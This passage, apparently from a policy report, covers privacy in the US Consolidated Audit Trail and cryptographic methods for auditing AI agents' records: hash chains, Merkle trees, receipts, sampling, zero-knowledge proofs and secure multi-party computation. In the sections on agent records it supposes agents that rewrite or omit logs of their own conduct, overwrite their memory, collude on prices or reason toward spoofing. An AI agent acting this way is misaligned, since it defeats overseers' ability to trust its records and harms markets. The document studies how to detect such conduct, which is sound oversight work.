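Either proposal would end the need to send thousands of people's details to identify a few. They differ mainly in where the answers would be stored. Under FIF's plan, each supervisor would keep its own answers, and FIF wants them deleted when the investigation ends. SIFMA's plan would keep the answers in one controlled place, leaving fewer copies to guard, but it would also bring names back into the trail a few at a time.

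A bill in the US Senate, S.658, would require firms to deliver requested personal data within 24 hours, rather than the current ten business days. The supervisor would then have to destroy the data, which would prevent it from accumulating. The SEC has asked whether short retention would lead supervisors to request the same data repeatedly. A court case two years later may also require the original reply as evidence, so much of the rule's value depends on when the retention period starts.

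The SEC has asked whether brokers could automate their replies. Automation could cut the wait from days to seconds, but if software at every broker answered any properly formatted request, a thief with a supervisor's login could collect names almost as easily as from a central list. A cap of 100 names per user per day would limit an intruder who goes unnoticed for a week to 700 names instead of millions. By March 2026 FINRA was considering how to build such a system, but it had not announced a design.

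### What supervisors lose by having to ask

Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw opposed the February 2025 exemption in a statement titled "Declawing the CAT", as CFO Brew's *SEC eliminates collection of names, addresses from Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025) reported. "We are wiping away the fingerprints from the scene of the crime," she wrote, as quoted by Grygo in the trade publication FTF News. Crenshaw argued that supervisors need complete data quickly in a crisis, and that delays lose investors money. She also asked whether the exemption would make it harder to spot certain kinds of manipulation, trace foreign ownership, and find and compensate fraud victims.

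SIFMA's chief executive, Kenneth Bentsen, called the decision "long overdue" and said the group had warned for a decade that the trail was a ripe target for criminals. In *Eliminating All PII from CAT* (PII is personally identifiable information), FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, wanted the SEC to go further, as it later did. Cook argued that supervisors could get names when they needed them, and that the trail would still show when one party was trading through several brokers, without identifying that party.

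FINRA's view deserves more weight than SIFMA's. FINRA polices brokers and uses the trail's data itself, so it would suffer if the change badly hurt investigations. SIFMA's members, however, could face lawsuits if a breach of the trail exposed their customers. Crenshaw's fingerprint comparison goes too far, because the customer code still ties the suspect to every trade. But she was right about the victims, since the SEC acknowledged in January that its staff would no longer be able to look up the names and addresses of defrauded investors in the trail.

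The SEC's own analysis also supports her on delay, though the SEC disagrees with her about how much the delay matters. A search of the trail's customer database generally took minutes, while a blue sheet reply could take up to ten business days. The SEC expected slower replies to affect investigations most often but seldom to delay them seriously, since most are not urgent and investigators usually end up contacting the brokers anyway. Routine surveillance would hardly change. The effect on reconstructing a market event could be much worse, because that work is urgent and may take hundreds of requests for a single stock on a single day.

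The names that supervisors need in such an event will often belong to institutions. By the SEC's figures, companies and other institutions made 86% of share trades in the second quarter of 2025, and 89% by value. The arguments for removing names were mostly about protecting individuals, so removing company names as well gave up a good deal of speed for a smaller gain in privacy. One reason for including companies was that their records often contain individuals' names. The SEC judged that the benefits justified the change, but it could not estimate how many extra requests would result or what they would cost brokers.

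Faster replies would shorten the delay, but under a purely request-based audit, with no pooled trades, a supervisor would still need a suspicion before it could ask a sensible question. Insider trading often provides one. After a company announces a takeover and its share price jumps, investigators ask every broker which clients bought shares in the weeks before. Layering through two brokers involves no such announcement, and each broker sees only ordinary behaviour, so nobody would know to ask. The US hybrid avoids this problem only because it still keeps the trades in a central store.

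A request also reveals confidential regulatory information to the broker, as the SEC noted. It added that losing foreign customers' details could delay "swift and covert actions" to protect the market. The disclosure matters most when an employee of the broker is part of the scheme, or when the customer is so valuable that someone is tempted to warn them. An investigator could hide the suspect's account in a list of fifty, but the supervisor would then also receive the details of 49 uninvolved people.

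The supervisor also has to trust the answer. A broker could send a false name, leave out a record or claim to have lost the file. In the hybrid, the other firms that handled an order also report it, so a missing trade would probably show up. A second broker could also contradict a false name. A supervisor of AI agents might have no second source for an agent's instructions or reasoning, so it would be much more important for firms to prove that they have not altered their records.

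### Fifty small stores against one large one

The arithmetic only partly supports the idea that spreading records among firms is safer than pooling them. Suppose that 50 firms each hold one-fiftieth of the records, and that each has an independent 4% chance per year of a breach that exposes everything it holds. The expected annual loss is 50 × 4% × 1/50, or 4% of all the records. One central store with the same chance of such a breach has the same expected loss.

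Leaving records with firms changes how the losses are distributed. The chance that at least one firm has a breach is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87%.

| In one year | 50 firms | One central store |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of records lost | 4% | 4% |
| Chance of at least one breach | 87% | 4% |
| Chance of losing a tenth or more | 4.9% | 4% |
| Chance of losing a fifth or more | About 1 in 40,000 | 4% |
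| Chance of losing everything | Practically zero | 4% |

Whether leaving records with firms is an improvement depends on the kind of record. A stolen Social Security number does about as much harm to its owner whether the thief took a thousand others or a hundred million, so scattering the numbers across firms makes breaches more frequent without reducing the expected harm to customers. Trading records, however, are worth more together than separately, because a thief who has every broker's records can see a large fund's whole buying plan instead of the part that went through one broker. On this reasoning, it would make more sense to scatter trading records than customers' personal details, which is the opposite of what the SEC has done.

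The 4% in the example is invented, and a central store can afford better security than a small broker. If the store's yearly risk were 2% and the firms' were 8%, leaving the records with the firms would quadruple the expected loss. Breaches are also not independent, because many firms buy the same software. If a flaw in a shared product had a 1% chance each year of exposing the records at all 50 firms at once, the chance of losing everything would rise from practically zero to 1%. Having to attack 50 firms might not deter a thief who uses AI, either. At the median cost of $168 in the UK AI Security Institute's test, 50 successful runs would cost $8,400 in computing, though attacking 50 real, defended companies would surely cost more.

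The best security argument for leaving names with brokers is that a central copy would add a target without removing any. Rules against money laundering require brokers to identify their customers and keep the records whether or not a central copy exists, so with 50 brokers, the central copy would be a 51st store. If each broker and the central copy have a 4% chance of a breach, adding the copy raises the chance that any given customer's record leaks from 4% to 1 − 0.96², or 7.8%. Even a very well-protected copy, with a risk of 0.5%, raises it to about 4.5%.

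Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, had objected that removing the names would do little for customers, because criminals could steal the same details from banks and brokers. The SEC replied that the change at least dealt with the risk that the trail's operators could control. Another copy adds risk even if the brokers' copies can also be stolen, which supports the SEC's position. But the supervisors' files of blue sheet replies are extra copies too. The SEC acknowledged that more requests could make a breach of those files worse, although the files would cover far fewer people than the trail did.

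### Asking for the records of AI agents

With agents, no single firm has the broker's role. The manufacturer whose agent bought 500 tonnes of steel has the instructions, including the $900 limit. The company that runs the model may have the reasoning and the tool calls, the payment service has the payment, and each seller has its side of the conversation. A supervisor would have to ask all of them and combine their records. That is practical only if every firm's records carry the same identifier for the agent instance, much as the trail gives a whole chain of orders one number.

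The US hybrid suggests a way to organise this. Each firm would keep the records it creates anyway, and a central index would hold only the instance's identifier, a pseudonymous identifier for the principal, the names of the firms that hold records, and the times of the activity. The index would contain no prices, messages or access tokens. It would still need protection, because a rival who saw that the manufacturer's agent had contacted six steel sellers in one morning could guess what it was about to buy. But it would contain much less than the trail does, and far less than a store of complete activity records.

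Something then has to prompt a request for the records, such as a price collapse or a complaint, or perhaps a pattern in the index itself. An analyst would see at once from the index that one principal was behind forty ticket-buying agents at nine retailers. The index would be much less help in detecting that rival shops' pricing agents had found a new way to keep prices high, because each agent would appear to be doing its normal work for its own shop. Customers would also have no reason to complain about a price they believed was competitive.

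Random audits could partly fill that gap, and a firm picked at random could not infer that anyone suspected it. If a supervisor examined 1% of episodes, and an agent misbehaved in 100 of them, the chance of drawing at least one bad episode would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The supervisor would still have to recognise the misconduct, and collusion may be invisible in one shop's records, so the supervisor would do better to choose a product and a day at random and request the records of every shop that sold the product that day.

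Ten business days is too slow for some purposes but adequate for others. An agent can place thousands of orders before an official finishes writing a request, but an exchange or retailer can stop it by blocking its account, without needing its records or its principal's name. Within minutes, the supervisor needs an automatic order to preserve evidence, because an agent may overwrite its own memory and firms may routinely delete logs. Software could return the principal's identity soon afterwards. The messages and reasoning, which are the most sensitive records, could wait a day or more while a person checks that the request is justified.

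Somebody also has to hold the names, and Chan and colleagues suggest a trusted intermediary, which would in effect run an identity escrow service. The ticket reseller would prove its identity to the service once and receive a code, which its agents would show to each retailer. A retailer would know that somebody accountable was behind the agent, but not who. If a supervisor found forty agents with the same code, it would ask the escrow service for the name, providing the code and its legal grounds for the request.

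Unlike a broker, the escrow service doesn't earn commission on the suspect's business, so it has less reason to warn the suspect. It also doesn't need to know what the agents have been doing. The service could protect its list by encrypting each name and giving half of the key to a separate organisation, so that a thief or a dishonest employee would need access to both organisations to read the names.

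If a customer's code is the same everywhere, retailers could combine their records to build a profile of that customer. The trail avoids this by never showing brokers the customer code. An escrow service could also make profiling harder by issuing a different code for each retailer and keeping the table that links them, but the supervisor would then need the service's help to notice the forty agents.

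Escrow also depends on the quality of the identity check. The trail's codes work well for Americans because each person normally has one Social Security number, but less well for foreigners who can present two identity documents. A reseller with forty shell companies could register each one and receive forty codes. Its agents would then appear to belong to forty unrelated customers, unless the escrow service had also checked who owned the companies.

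## Making firm-held records hard to alter or omit

A firm that keeps its own records can edit them before handing them over, and so can its agent if the agent has write access to the files. Suppose a supervisor suspects a trading firm of spoofing and asks for its agent's activity records, four of which are relevant.

| Record | Contents |
|---|---|
| r₁ | Instruction: buy 1,000 shares as cheaply as possible |
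| r₂ | Agent's reasoning: a large sell order will push the price down, and can be cancelled afterwards |
| r₃ | Offer to sell 10,000 shares at $10.03 |
| r₄ | Purchase of 1,000 shares at $9.98 |

The exchange has its own copy of the offer and the purchase, but only the firm has the reasoning, which is the best evidence of intent. The firm would like to replace r₂ with something innocent, such as "the price looks high, so sell some of the existing holding".

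A commitment, which is a short cryptographic fingerprint of the records, would expose the replacement. The firm gives the commitment to the supervisor before anyone asks to see the records.

### Chaining the records together

Commitments rely on hash functions, which turn a file of any length into a short code. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 64-character code. The same file always gives the same code, changing one comma gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code.

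The firm can link its records by feeding each code into the next calculation. Writing H for the hash function, it computes:

1. s₁ = H(r₁)
2. s₂ = H(s₁, r₂)
3. s₃ = H(s₂, r₃)
4. s₄ = H(s₃, r₄)

This is a hash chain. At the end of the day, the firm sends s₄ to the supervisor and keeps everything else. Months later, the supervisor can request the four records and repeat the calculations. If the firm has rewritten r₂, then s₂, s₃ and s₄ all come out differently, and the new s₄ doesn't match the one the supervisor has held since the day of the trades.

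Without the outside copy, the firm could rewrite r₂, recalculate the later codes and hand over a chain with no visible break. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design that keeps an agent's log on a separate machine, has the same limit. Somebody with full control of the log can rewrite all of it, and only a code stored elsewhere would reveal the change.

A firm that lodges one code a day can alter or delete that day's records before lodging it. Hourly codes would leave it less time. The supervisor should also accept only one code per firm per period, because a firm could otherwise keep both an accurate log and a sanitised one, lodge codes for both, and decide later which log to produce.

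Frequent lodging takes little time. Sharif (2026) estimates in *Agent Audit Trail* that hashing and signing a record takes about 2 milliseconds. Getting an independent timestamp takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, but a firm can timestamp a whole batch at once.

### Revealing one record without the others

To check r₂ against this chain, the supervisor also needs r₃ and r₄, since the final code depends on them. In a real log, the later records might concern thousands of other customers. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the records in pairs:

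1. Hash each record: a = H(r₁), b = H(r₂), c = H(r₃), d = H(r₄).
2. Hash the codes in pairs: g = H(a, b) and h = H(c, d).
3. Hash those two codes to get the root: k = H(g, h).

The supervisor stores only the root, k. To reveal r₂, the firm sends it with a and h. The supervisor computes b from r₂, then g from a and b, then the root from g and h, and compares the result with k. An altered r₂ would give the wrong root. The supervisor never sees the other three records.

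The number of extra codes grows slowly as the log gets longer. For one record out of a million, the firm sends 20 codes. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work by Crosby and Wallach in which 3 kilobytes of proof were enough for a log of 80 million events.

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) uses the same structure for public logs of websites' security certificates. It also defines a consistency proof, which shows that new records were added to a log without changing the earlier ones. Suppose the trading firm adds three more records, whose combined code is l. The new root is H(k, l). The firm sends l, and the supervisor checks that combining it with the old root, k, gives the new root. The check would fail if the firm had changed any of the first four records.

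Laurie and colleagues warn that a dishonest log operator can show different versions of the log to different readers. Two supervisors of the same firm would therefore need to compare the roots they received.

### What a thief would get

The supervisor would need to store very little data. If each of the 1,768 brokers that report to the US audit trail lodged one root an hour, the supervisor would receive about 1.4 megabytes a day. A thief who copied the roots could not work backwards from them to the trades. The thief would learn when firms had lodged codes, which could matter if firms lodged a separate code for every transaction, but hourly roots would reveal almost nothing.

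The exception is a code for something guessable, like the hashed Social Security numbers in the US audit trail. If the steel buyer's log contained a hash of its maximum price alone, a rival could hash the few thousand plausible whole-dollar prices and look for a match. A root covering thousands of records is much safer because a thief would have to guess every record at once, but codes for single records are sometimes disclosed too. In the example above, revealing r₂ also means handing over a, the hash of r₁.

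The firm can prevent this by adding a long random value to each record before hashing it. It keeps the value with the record and reveals both together. With 128 random bits, an attacker would have about 3 × 10³⁸ values to try for each guess at the price, which is far too many.

Sharif's format stores hashes of an agent's inputs, outputs and reasoning instead of the originals, but it does not require a random value in those hashes. Sharif says in the draft that nobody can reverse the hash of an action's full content. That is true in practice for a long conversation, but it may not be for a one-line instruction to buy steel, which someone might guess and check against the hash. Sharif also recommends keeping this hash after a firm erases the content at a customer's request, so someone might still be able to recover a guessable record after its deletion.

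### False entries and missing ones

A commitment shows that a record has not changed since the firm lodged the code, but not that the record was true or that the firm entered every action. If the trading firm's software writes the innocent reasoning into r₂ from the start, every check will pass.

Zhao (2026) proves the second limit in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* by comparing two possible histories. In one, an agent sends two emails, both with a person's approval. In the other, it also sends a third without approval and leaves it out of the log. The logs are identical, so no test that reads only the log can tell the two histories apart. Hashes and signatures don't help, because they would be identical too.

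Zhao also cites *Hearsay*, an experiment on software that runs an agent and logs its own activity. The researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

Builders of these systems differ in how openly they acknowledge this. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) says it does not attempt completeness. *Mandato* (2026), which checks an agent's actions against digitally signed permissions, says an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator. That may be true for calls that pass through Mandato's checkpoint, but Zhao's argument still applies to any call that bypasses it.

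Privacy law creates another gap. When a customer demands erasure, Sharif's format replaces the record with a marker that retains the original's hash and gives a reason for the deletion. The checking software accepts the break in the chain. A firm could delete an embarrassing r₂ the same way and cite data protection. The supervisor would know that a record had been deleted, but not what it contained. In *aiAuthZ*, by contrast, erasure removes only the encrypted contents and keeps the system's decision about each action, so the chain still verifies and less evidence is lost. In either design, the supervisor would want a firm to justify deleting records about a trade under investigation.

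### Getting a second account

A supervisor cannot verify a firm's log from the log alone, so it needs another record to compare it with. The US audit trail already provides one by requiring both firms to report when one passes an order to the other. Firms could get some of the same benefit without pooling their data. When the steel buyer's agent agrees a price with the seller's agent, both agents could write the deal in the same standard form, add the same random value, and each lodge a hash of the result. If the hashes matched, the supervisor would know that the two firms agree on what happened, without seeing the price. An unmatched hash would give the supervisor a specific reason to request the record.

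The comparison has to look for both log entries with no counterpart, which may be inventions, and counterparts with no log entry, which may be omissions. In Zhao's worked example, an agent's signed log passes every cryptographic check but lists only three emails with attachments, while the company's mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The gateway's record doesn't show who sent the fourth email, because a person may have used the same account. Establishing that the agent sent it would require another record, such as which program had logged in.

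Matching the two sides' records fails when both want to hide the same thing. If two rival shops' pricing agents agreed to keep prices high, both shops would leave those messages out of their records. Matching also can't check the record of an agent's reasoning, because no second party has a record to compare it with.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol called Sello, in which the services an agent uses sign receipts. A bank, for example, would confirm what payment the agent requested and when.

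1. The agent calls a service and presents an access token that includes its owner's public encryption key.
2. The service checks the token, then carries out the request or refuses it.
3. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output.
4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it with the service's own key, and sends it to a public log.
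5. The owner later collects the receipts and compares them with the agent's account of what it did.

The agent and the company running it cannot forge a receipt, because they don't have the service's signing key. Creating a receipt takes about 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop, and the owner could verify 100,000 of them in about 32 seconds. Those figures leave out the time to send receipts to a public log.

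Sello protects an owner from a dishonest agent or operator, but a supervisor may be investigating the owner, and only the owner can decrypt the receipts. Services could encrypt a second copy for the supervisor, but then anyone who stole the supervisor's key could read every receipt in a public log, which would recreate the dangerous central store. It would be safer for the supervisor to use the visible parts of each log entry, which show the service that signed it and a hash of the agent's token. A supervisor who counts 20 entries for a token can ask the owner to decrypt all 20, and will know that one is missing if the owner produces only 19.

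The count is reliable only if the log returns every entry, which Sello does not guarantee. An agent that acts without calling a participating service leaves no receipt, and a service could conspire with the firm to sign false ones. The larger obstacle is that services have no reason to take part, and Figuera put adoption in 2026 at zero.

A firm can also move the log out of the agent's reach by sending all the agent's traffic through a gateway that records it. This protects against an agent that alters or omits records of its own conduct, as long as the agent has no other route to the outside world. Sharif sorts deployments into five levels of trust and recommends such a recorder for all but the lowest two, because the recorder has no incentive to change the record. But a firm that runs its own gateway still has that incentive. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that a log in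 the operator's own domain does not "remove the operator from the trust model". Sharif's implementation notes suggest a better arrangement, in which a compliance team or an outside auditor controls a second copy that nobody can edit. An outside auditor would be better for a firm under investigation. The auditor's copy would also need protection, so it should contain only the fields needed for the comparison.

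### How much random checking achieves

A supervisor with access to a second set of records can compare a sample rather than all of them. In *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores*, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues (2007) used random sampling to check that a remote server still held a client's files without downloading them. A supervisor could test firms in the same way and discover lost records before investigators need them.

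If a firm has falsified a share *p* of its records, one random check misses the falsification with probability 1 − *p*. All *n* checks miss with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of catching at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Share of records falsified | Chance that 300 checks catch one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |
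| 0.01% | 3% | About 30,000 |

Three hundred checks work about as well on a billion records as on a million if the same share is false. They strongly deter wholesale falsification, but a firm that falsifies only its most incriminating records will usually escape detection. If r₂ is the only false record in a million, 300 checks have a 0.03% chance of finding it.

The supervisor can improve its odds of finding a false record by choosing which records to check. Suppose 20 of a firm's 200,000 records (0.01%) are false, and all 20 concern large orders that the agent cancelled within a second. If the firm has 2,000 records of such orders, 1% of them are false, and checking 300 of them at random gives at least a 95% chance of finding a false one.

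The formula assumes that the supervisor recognises a false record when it draws one, which requires an independent source to check against. The firm also must not know which records the supervisor will choose until it has lodged its commitment. Omitted records can't appear in a sample of the firm's own log, so to catch them the supervisor has to sample somebody else's records, such as an exchange's list of orders, and look for each one in the firm's log.

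### Proving that a hidden record follows a rule

A spot check still shows the supervisor some private records. A zero-knowledge proof would let a firm prove that a sealed record satisfies a rule without revealing the record. For example, a rule might forbid a purchasing agent from exceeding its principal's price limit. The supervisor already has the root of the steel buyer's log. The buyer's software proves both that the buyer has records which produce this root and that the agreed price in those records is no higher than the limit. The supervisor learns that the agent obeyed the rule, but doesn't see the $840 price or the $900 limit.

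In one common family of designs, the software translates the claim into a long list of equations that all balance only if the claim is true. It encodes the firm's numbers as polynomials, expressions such as 3*x*² + 2*x* + 1, and the supervisor checks them at a random value of *x*. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than one million values. If the supervisor picks from 2¹²⁸ possible values, a false answer has about a 3 × 10⁻³³ chance of passing one check. A single error changes the encoding at almost every value of *x*, so this check, unlike an ordinary spot check, can catch one false entry among a million. Extra random numbers in the encoding hide the firm's data.

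These proofs take the firm a lot of computation. One basic step of SHA-256 becomes roughly 25,000 to 30,000 equations. Proving that a single record belongs to a tree of a million takes about 40 such steps, or over a million equations, and checking the price limit adds more. Without a proof, an ordinary computer can do the same hashing in well under a millisecond. Newer hash functions designed for these proofs need only a few hundred equations per step, but a firm would have to use them from the day it first sealed its records.

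Zero-knowledge proofs suit matching known patterns, because someone has to write the rule precisely in advance. They are of little use in searching for unknown patterns, where an analyst needs to explore the records. There is also no obvious way to translate a rule such as "the agent did not intend to mislead other traders" into equations. A proof can be valid even when the record is false, so the supervisor still needs the second account.

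### The draft standards of 2026

Firms can compare records only if they write them in compatible formats. Several people have proposed formats in internet drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. These drafts expire after six months unless someone replaces them, and most are individual proposals that the IETF has not endorsed.

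Sharif's draft, dated 19 August 2026, is the most detailed on the log itself. Each record names the agent, its software version, the session, the type of action and the outcome, and includes the hash of the previous record. For high-risk systems, the agent or its gateway must write one record before the agent moves money, changes outside data or delegates work, and another afterwards. The first record is meant to prove that somebody or something authorised the action in advance. A dishonest firm could still write both records later and backdate the first, unless an outside service had timestamped it. The draft recommends such timestamps for its more trusted deployments but does not require them.

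Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, are more concerned with connecting different parties' records. In their example, a user asks for a cheap flight and ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket after the user's agent deals with a booking agency's agent, which in turn deals with an airline's agent. The user, the agents and the services would each keep records with a shared identifier so that the agent at fault could be found. They could register only hashes with an outside log and keep the conversations private. The draft, dated 7 September, outlines work to be done and does not yet provide a format that a firm could adopt.

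Other drafts differ over who vouches for the record. In *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), the agent's operator issues it, so a dishonest operator could still issue a false one. *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) assigns this role to the platform that issued the agent's identity, but requires entries only for events such as creating, suspending or retiring an agent. Those entries would help a supervisor establish which agents existed, but not what they did. Both drafts were due to expire in autumn 2026.

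An IETF working group has adopted AIMS, a draft on identity and permissions for agents. The draft requires logs that reveal tampering, but Zhao points out that its minimum fields include the action an agent requested and not details such as the recipient. A log that met the minimum could therefore show that an agent had sent an email but not to whom, or that it had placed an order but not for how many shares.

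One of the more settled foundations is *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, an IETF Proposed Standard by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues. It describes how a log should register signed statements and issue receipts for them. It was written mainly for software suppliers, but Emirdag, Hood, and Kühlewind and Birkholz all build on it.

None of this obliges a bank, retailer or exchange to keep a second record of what somebody else's agent did. Kühlewind and Birkholz say their design does not solve the problem of a service that refuses to record, or of parties who all collude. US brokers and exchanges report both sides of a hand-over because the SEC requires it. A supervisor that wants the same from the services agents use will probably need a similar rule.

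## Computing on records that are never pooled

Sealing records makes them more trustworthy, but a supervisor still has to read them, and every reply from a firm adds to the files the supervisor must guard. Secure multi-party computation can avoid this when the supervisor wants only the result of a calculation. The firms exchange scrambled numbers, and the supervisor learns the result without receiving any records.

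The financial crisis of 2007–2009 gave economists a reason to take up the idea. Abbe, Khandani and Lo point out in *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (2011) that before 2010 even AIG and Lehman Brothers did not have to tell any regulator how much they had borrowed or how exposed they were to their trading partners. Financial firms treat such figures as trade secrets because they can rarely patent their methods.

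### Adding up secret numbers

Suppose three platforms, A, B and C, run trading agents for their customers. Many of the agents have standing instructions to sell a certain share if its price falls by 5%. The supervisor wants to know how many shares they would sell in total, because a large total could turn a small fall into a collapse. Each platform knows its own figure but doesn't want its rivals to learn it.

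The secure-sum protocol of Abbe and colleagues gives the supervisor the total. Their worked example uses the secret numbers 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which can represent millions of shares here. The arithmetic is modulo 3, meaning numbers wrap around at 3 like hours on a clock, so 3.6 becomes 0.6 and −2 becomes 1.

1. Each platform draws a random number between 0 and 3 for each of the other two, and sends it privately.
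2. Each platform takes its secret number, adds the random numbers it received, subtracts the ones it sent, and publishes the result modulo 3.
3. Anyone can then add the three published values, again modulo 3.

| Platform | Secret | Received | Sent | Published value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1.1 from B, 0.3 from C | 1.4 to B, 2.1 to C | 0.1 + 1.4 − 3.5 = −2, which becomes 1 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.4 from A, 2.9 from C | 1.1 to A, 2.3 to C | 0.2 + 4.3 − 3.4 = 1.1 |
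| C | 0.3 | 2.1 from A, 2.3 from B | 0.3 to A, 2.9 to B | 0.3 + 4.4 − 3.2 = 1.5 |

The published values add up to 3.6, which becomes 0.6. This is the correct total because the platform that received each random number added it and the platform that sent it subtracted it.

The published values reveal only the sum, even to A, which knows four of the six random numbers. If A removes those four from the other platforms' published values, it gets 0.8 for B and 2.7 for C. The 0.8 is B's secret plus the difference between the two random numbers that B and C exchanged, which A never saw. Moving a random distance around a clock makes every final position equally likely, so A would be just as likely to see 0.8 if B's secret were 0.4 instead of 0.2. A can add 0.8 and 2.7 to get 3.5, or 0.5 modulo 3, which is the sum of B's and C's secrets, but it could also have found that by subtracting its own 0.1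 from the total.

The protocol requires participants to exchange very little data. If all 1,768 brokers that report to the US audit trail took part, they would exchange about 3.1 million random numbers. Abbe and colleagues tried the protocol on 24 years of published figures for property loans at Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo, and it reproduced the true totals. They suggest that using the protocol to calculate a live index of hedging in stock-index futures could have given early warning of the flash crash of May 2010. The audit trail does not cover those futures.

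To learn whether the potential sales are spread out or come mostly from one platform, which the total doesn't show, the supervisor can use a Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of the participants' shares of the total. Computing it takes two runs of the protocol. The first gives the total, 0.6. Each platform then divides its own figure by 0.6 and squares the result, and the second run adds up the squares: (1/6)² + (1/3)² + (1/2)² = 0.389. Three equal platforms would score 0.333, and a single platform with all the sales would score 1, so the supervisor learns that the potential sales are fairly evenly spread.

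With only three participants, though, the two results together reveal too much. A already knows that B's and C's figures add up to 0.5. From the index, it can also calculate that the squares of those figures add up to 0.13, so the figures must be 0.2 and 0.3. With four or more platforms, many different sets of figures would fit both results.

### From sums to other calculations

The random numbers in the secure sum are a form of secret sharing, in which a party splits a number into random-looking pieces called shares. For example, a platform working modulo 101 can split 6 into 50, 20 and 37, which add up to 107, which is 6 modulo 101. Anybody who holds only two of the shares learns nothing about the number. To add two secrets, each party only has to add the shares it holds. Multiplying them is harder because it involves products of shares that different parties hold.

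A supervisor could use multiplication to check whether two platforms' agents tend to buy at the same moments, which could make price swings worse. Each platform lists how much its agents bought in each minute of the day. The protocol multiplies the two platforms' figures for each minute and adds up the products, which is the main step in calculating a correlation. If A's agents bought 6,000 shares in one minute and B's bought 7,000, the product for that minute is 42 million. One of the protocols that Abbe and colleagues describe uses a third party, C, which has no data of its own.

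1. A splits 6 into 50, 20 and 37. B splits 7 into 30, 60 and 18.
2. A sends 50 and 20 to B, and 37 to C. B sends 30 and 60 to A, and 18 to C.
3. Multiplying (50 + 20 + 37) by (30 + 60 + 18) takes nine smaller multiplications. A can do four of them, (50 + 37) × (30 + 60), which give 53 modulo 101. B can do another four, 18 × (50 + 20) + 20 × (30 + 60), which give 30. C does the last one, 37 × 18, which gives 60.
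4. The parties add 53, 30 and 60 with a secure sum. The result is 143, which becomes 42, or 6 × 7.

The platforms should reveal only the total for the whole day. If they revealed the 42, A could divide it by its own 6 and learn B's figure.

A computer stores data as ones and zeros, and any calculation on them, such as comparing two numbers, breaks down into a long series of additions and multiplications called a circuit. The parties work through the circuit one step at a time, using only shares, and combine the shares only for the final result. *Applications of Secure Multi-Party Computation in Financial Services* (2026) lists Value-at-Risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day, among the measures that institutions can calculate jointly this way.

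A supervisor could also use a circuit to catch a manipulator who splits orders between brokers. The circuit would look for customer codes with large sell orders at one broker, a purchase at another, and cancellations soon afterwards. An audit based purely on requests would miss this customer, but a joint calculation could reveal only the matching codes.

The same techniques can search for a person. *Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence* (2024) describes how a financial intelligence unit, the government office that analyses reports of money laundering, could find which people on its list are customers of which banks without seeing the banks' full customer lists or showing the banks its own. The National Institute of Statistical Sciences' *Secure Statistical Analysis of Distributed Data* (2014) explains one method. A broker whose customers have the numbers 12, 35 and 47 can write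 the formula (*y* − 12)(*y* − 35)(*y* − 47), which equals zero only for those three numbers. A supervisor looking for customer 35 can then learn the formula's value at 35 without seeing the formula or revealing to the broker which number was tested.

This would help an analyst who has a tip about insider trading but doesn't know which broker the suspect uses. The analyst could query all 1,768 brokers without warning any of them. But the secrecy would also help a dishonest official look up a neighbour, since no broker could notice the improper search. Somebody independent would have to approve the names before they went into the calculation.

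### Participants who collude or cheat

Abbe and colleagues assume in their proofs that everyone follows the protocol and nobody colludes, but their secure sum withstands collusion quite well. If a fourth platform, D, joined the other three, and A and B pooled everything they knew, A and B could find the total for C and D but not either platform's own figure, because C and D would have exchanged random numbers that nobody else saw.

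The National Institute of Statistical Sciences describes a simpler but more fragile protocol for computing a sum. The first firm adds a large random number to its figure and passes the result to the second firm. Each firm adds its own figure and passes the running total on until it returns to the first firm, which subtracts the random number. This takes far fewer messages, but the two firms on either side of another firm can compare the totals they handled and learn its figure.

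Cryptographers distinguish "honest but curious" participants, who follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from its messages, from malicious ones, who may send anything. *Cryptography and the Economics of Supervisory Information* (Flood, Katz and colleagues, 2013), a working paper of the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, summarises how much collusion a general-purpose protocol can withstand. With 21 participants, it can protect the rest against up to 10 colluders who are honest but curious. If the colluders are malicious, the limit falls to 6, or stays at 10 if there is a channel that guarantees everyone receives the same message.

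These limits hold however much computing power the colluders have. But if participants are willing to rely on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, as ordinary encryption does, each one's data is safe even if all 20 others collude. However, a cheat may be able to learn the result and then stop the protocol before anyone else learns it, though a supervisor would notice that it had received no answer.

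### A middle ground between secrecy and publication

Flood and colleagues argue that financial supervisors usually either keep information secret or publish it, partly because they cannot be sure that data shared with a few people will go no further. Secure computation and protected statistics let supervisors release chosen results while keeping the underlying data confidential. The paper proposes three uses for these methods.

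One is an index of stress in the financial system. The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland had two versions, one based on public data and one that added confidential data from bank supervision. The confidential version was a much better indicator at the height of the 2008 crisis, but the Cleveland Fed could not publish it. The paper suggests publishing an index that uses the confidential data but hides each institution's contribution. Another is giving outside researchers useful data on tens of millions of mortgages and credit cards. Researchers mostly want general patterns, so the data could be altered to protect individual borrowers. In both cases, the main difficulty is making the output safe to publish.

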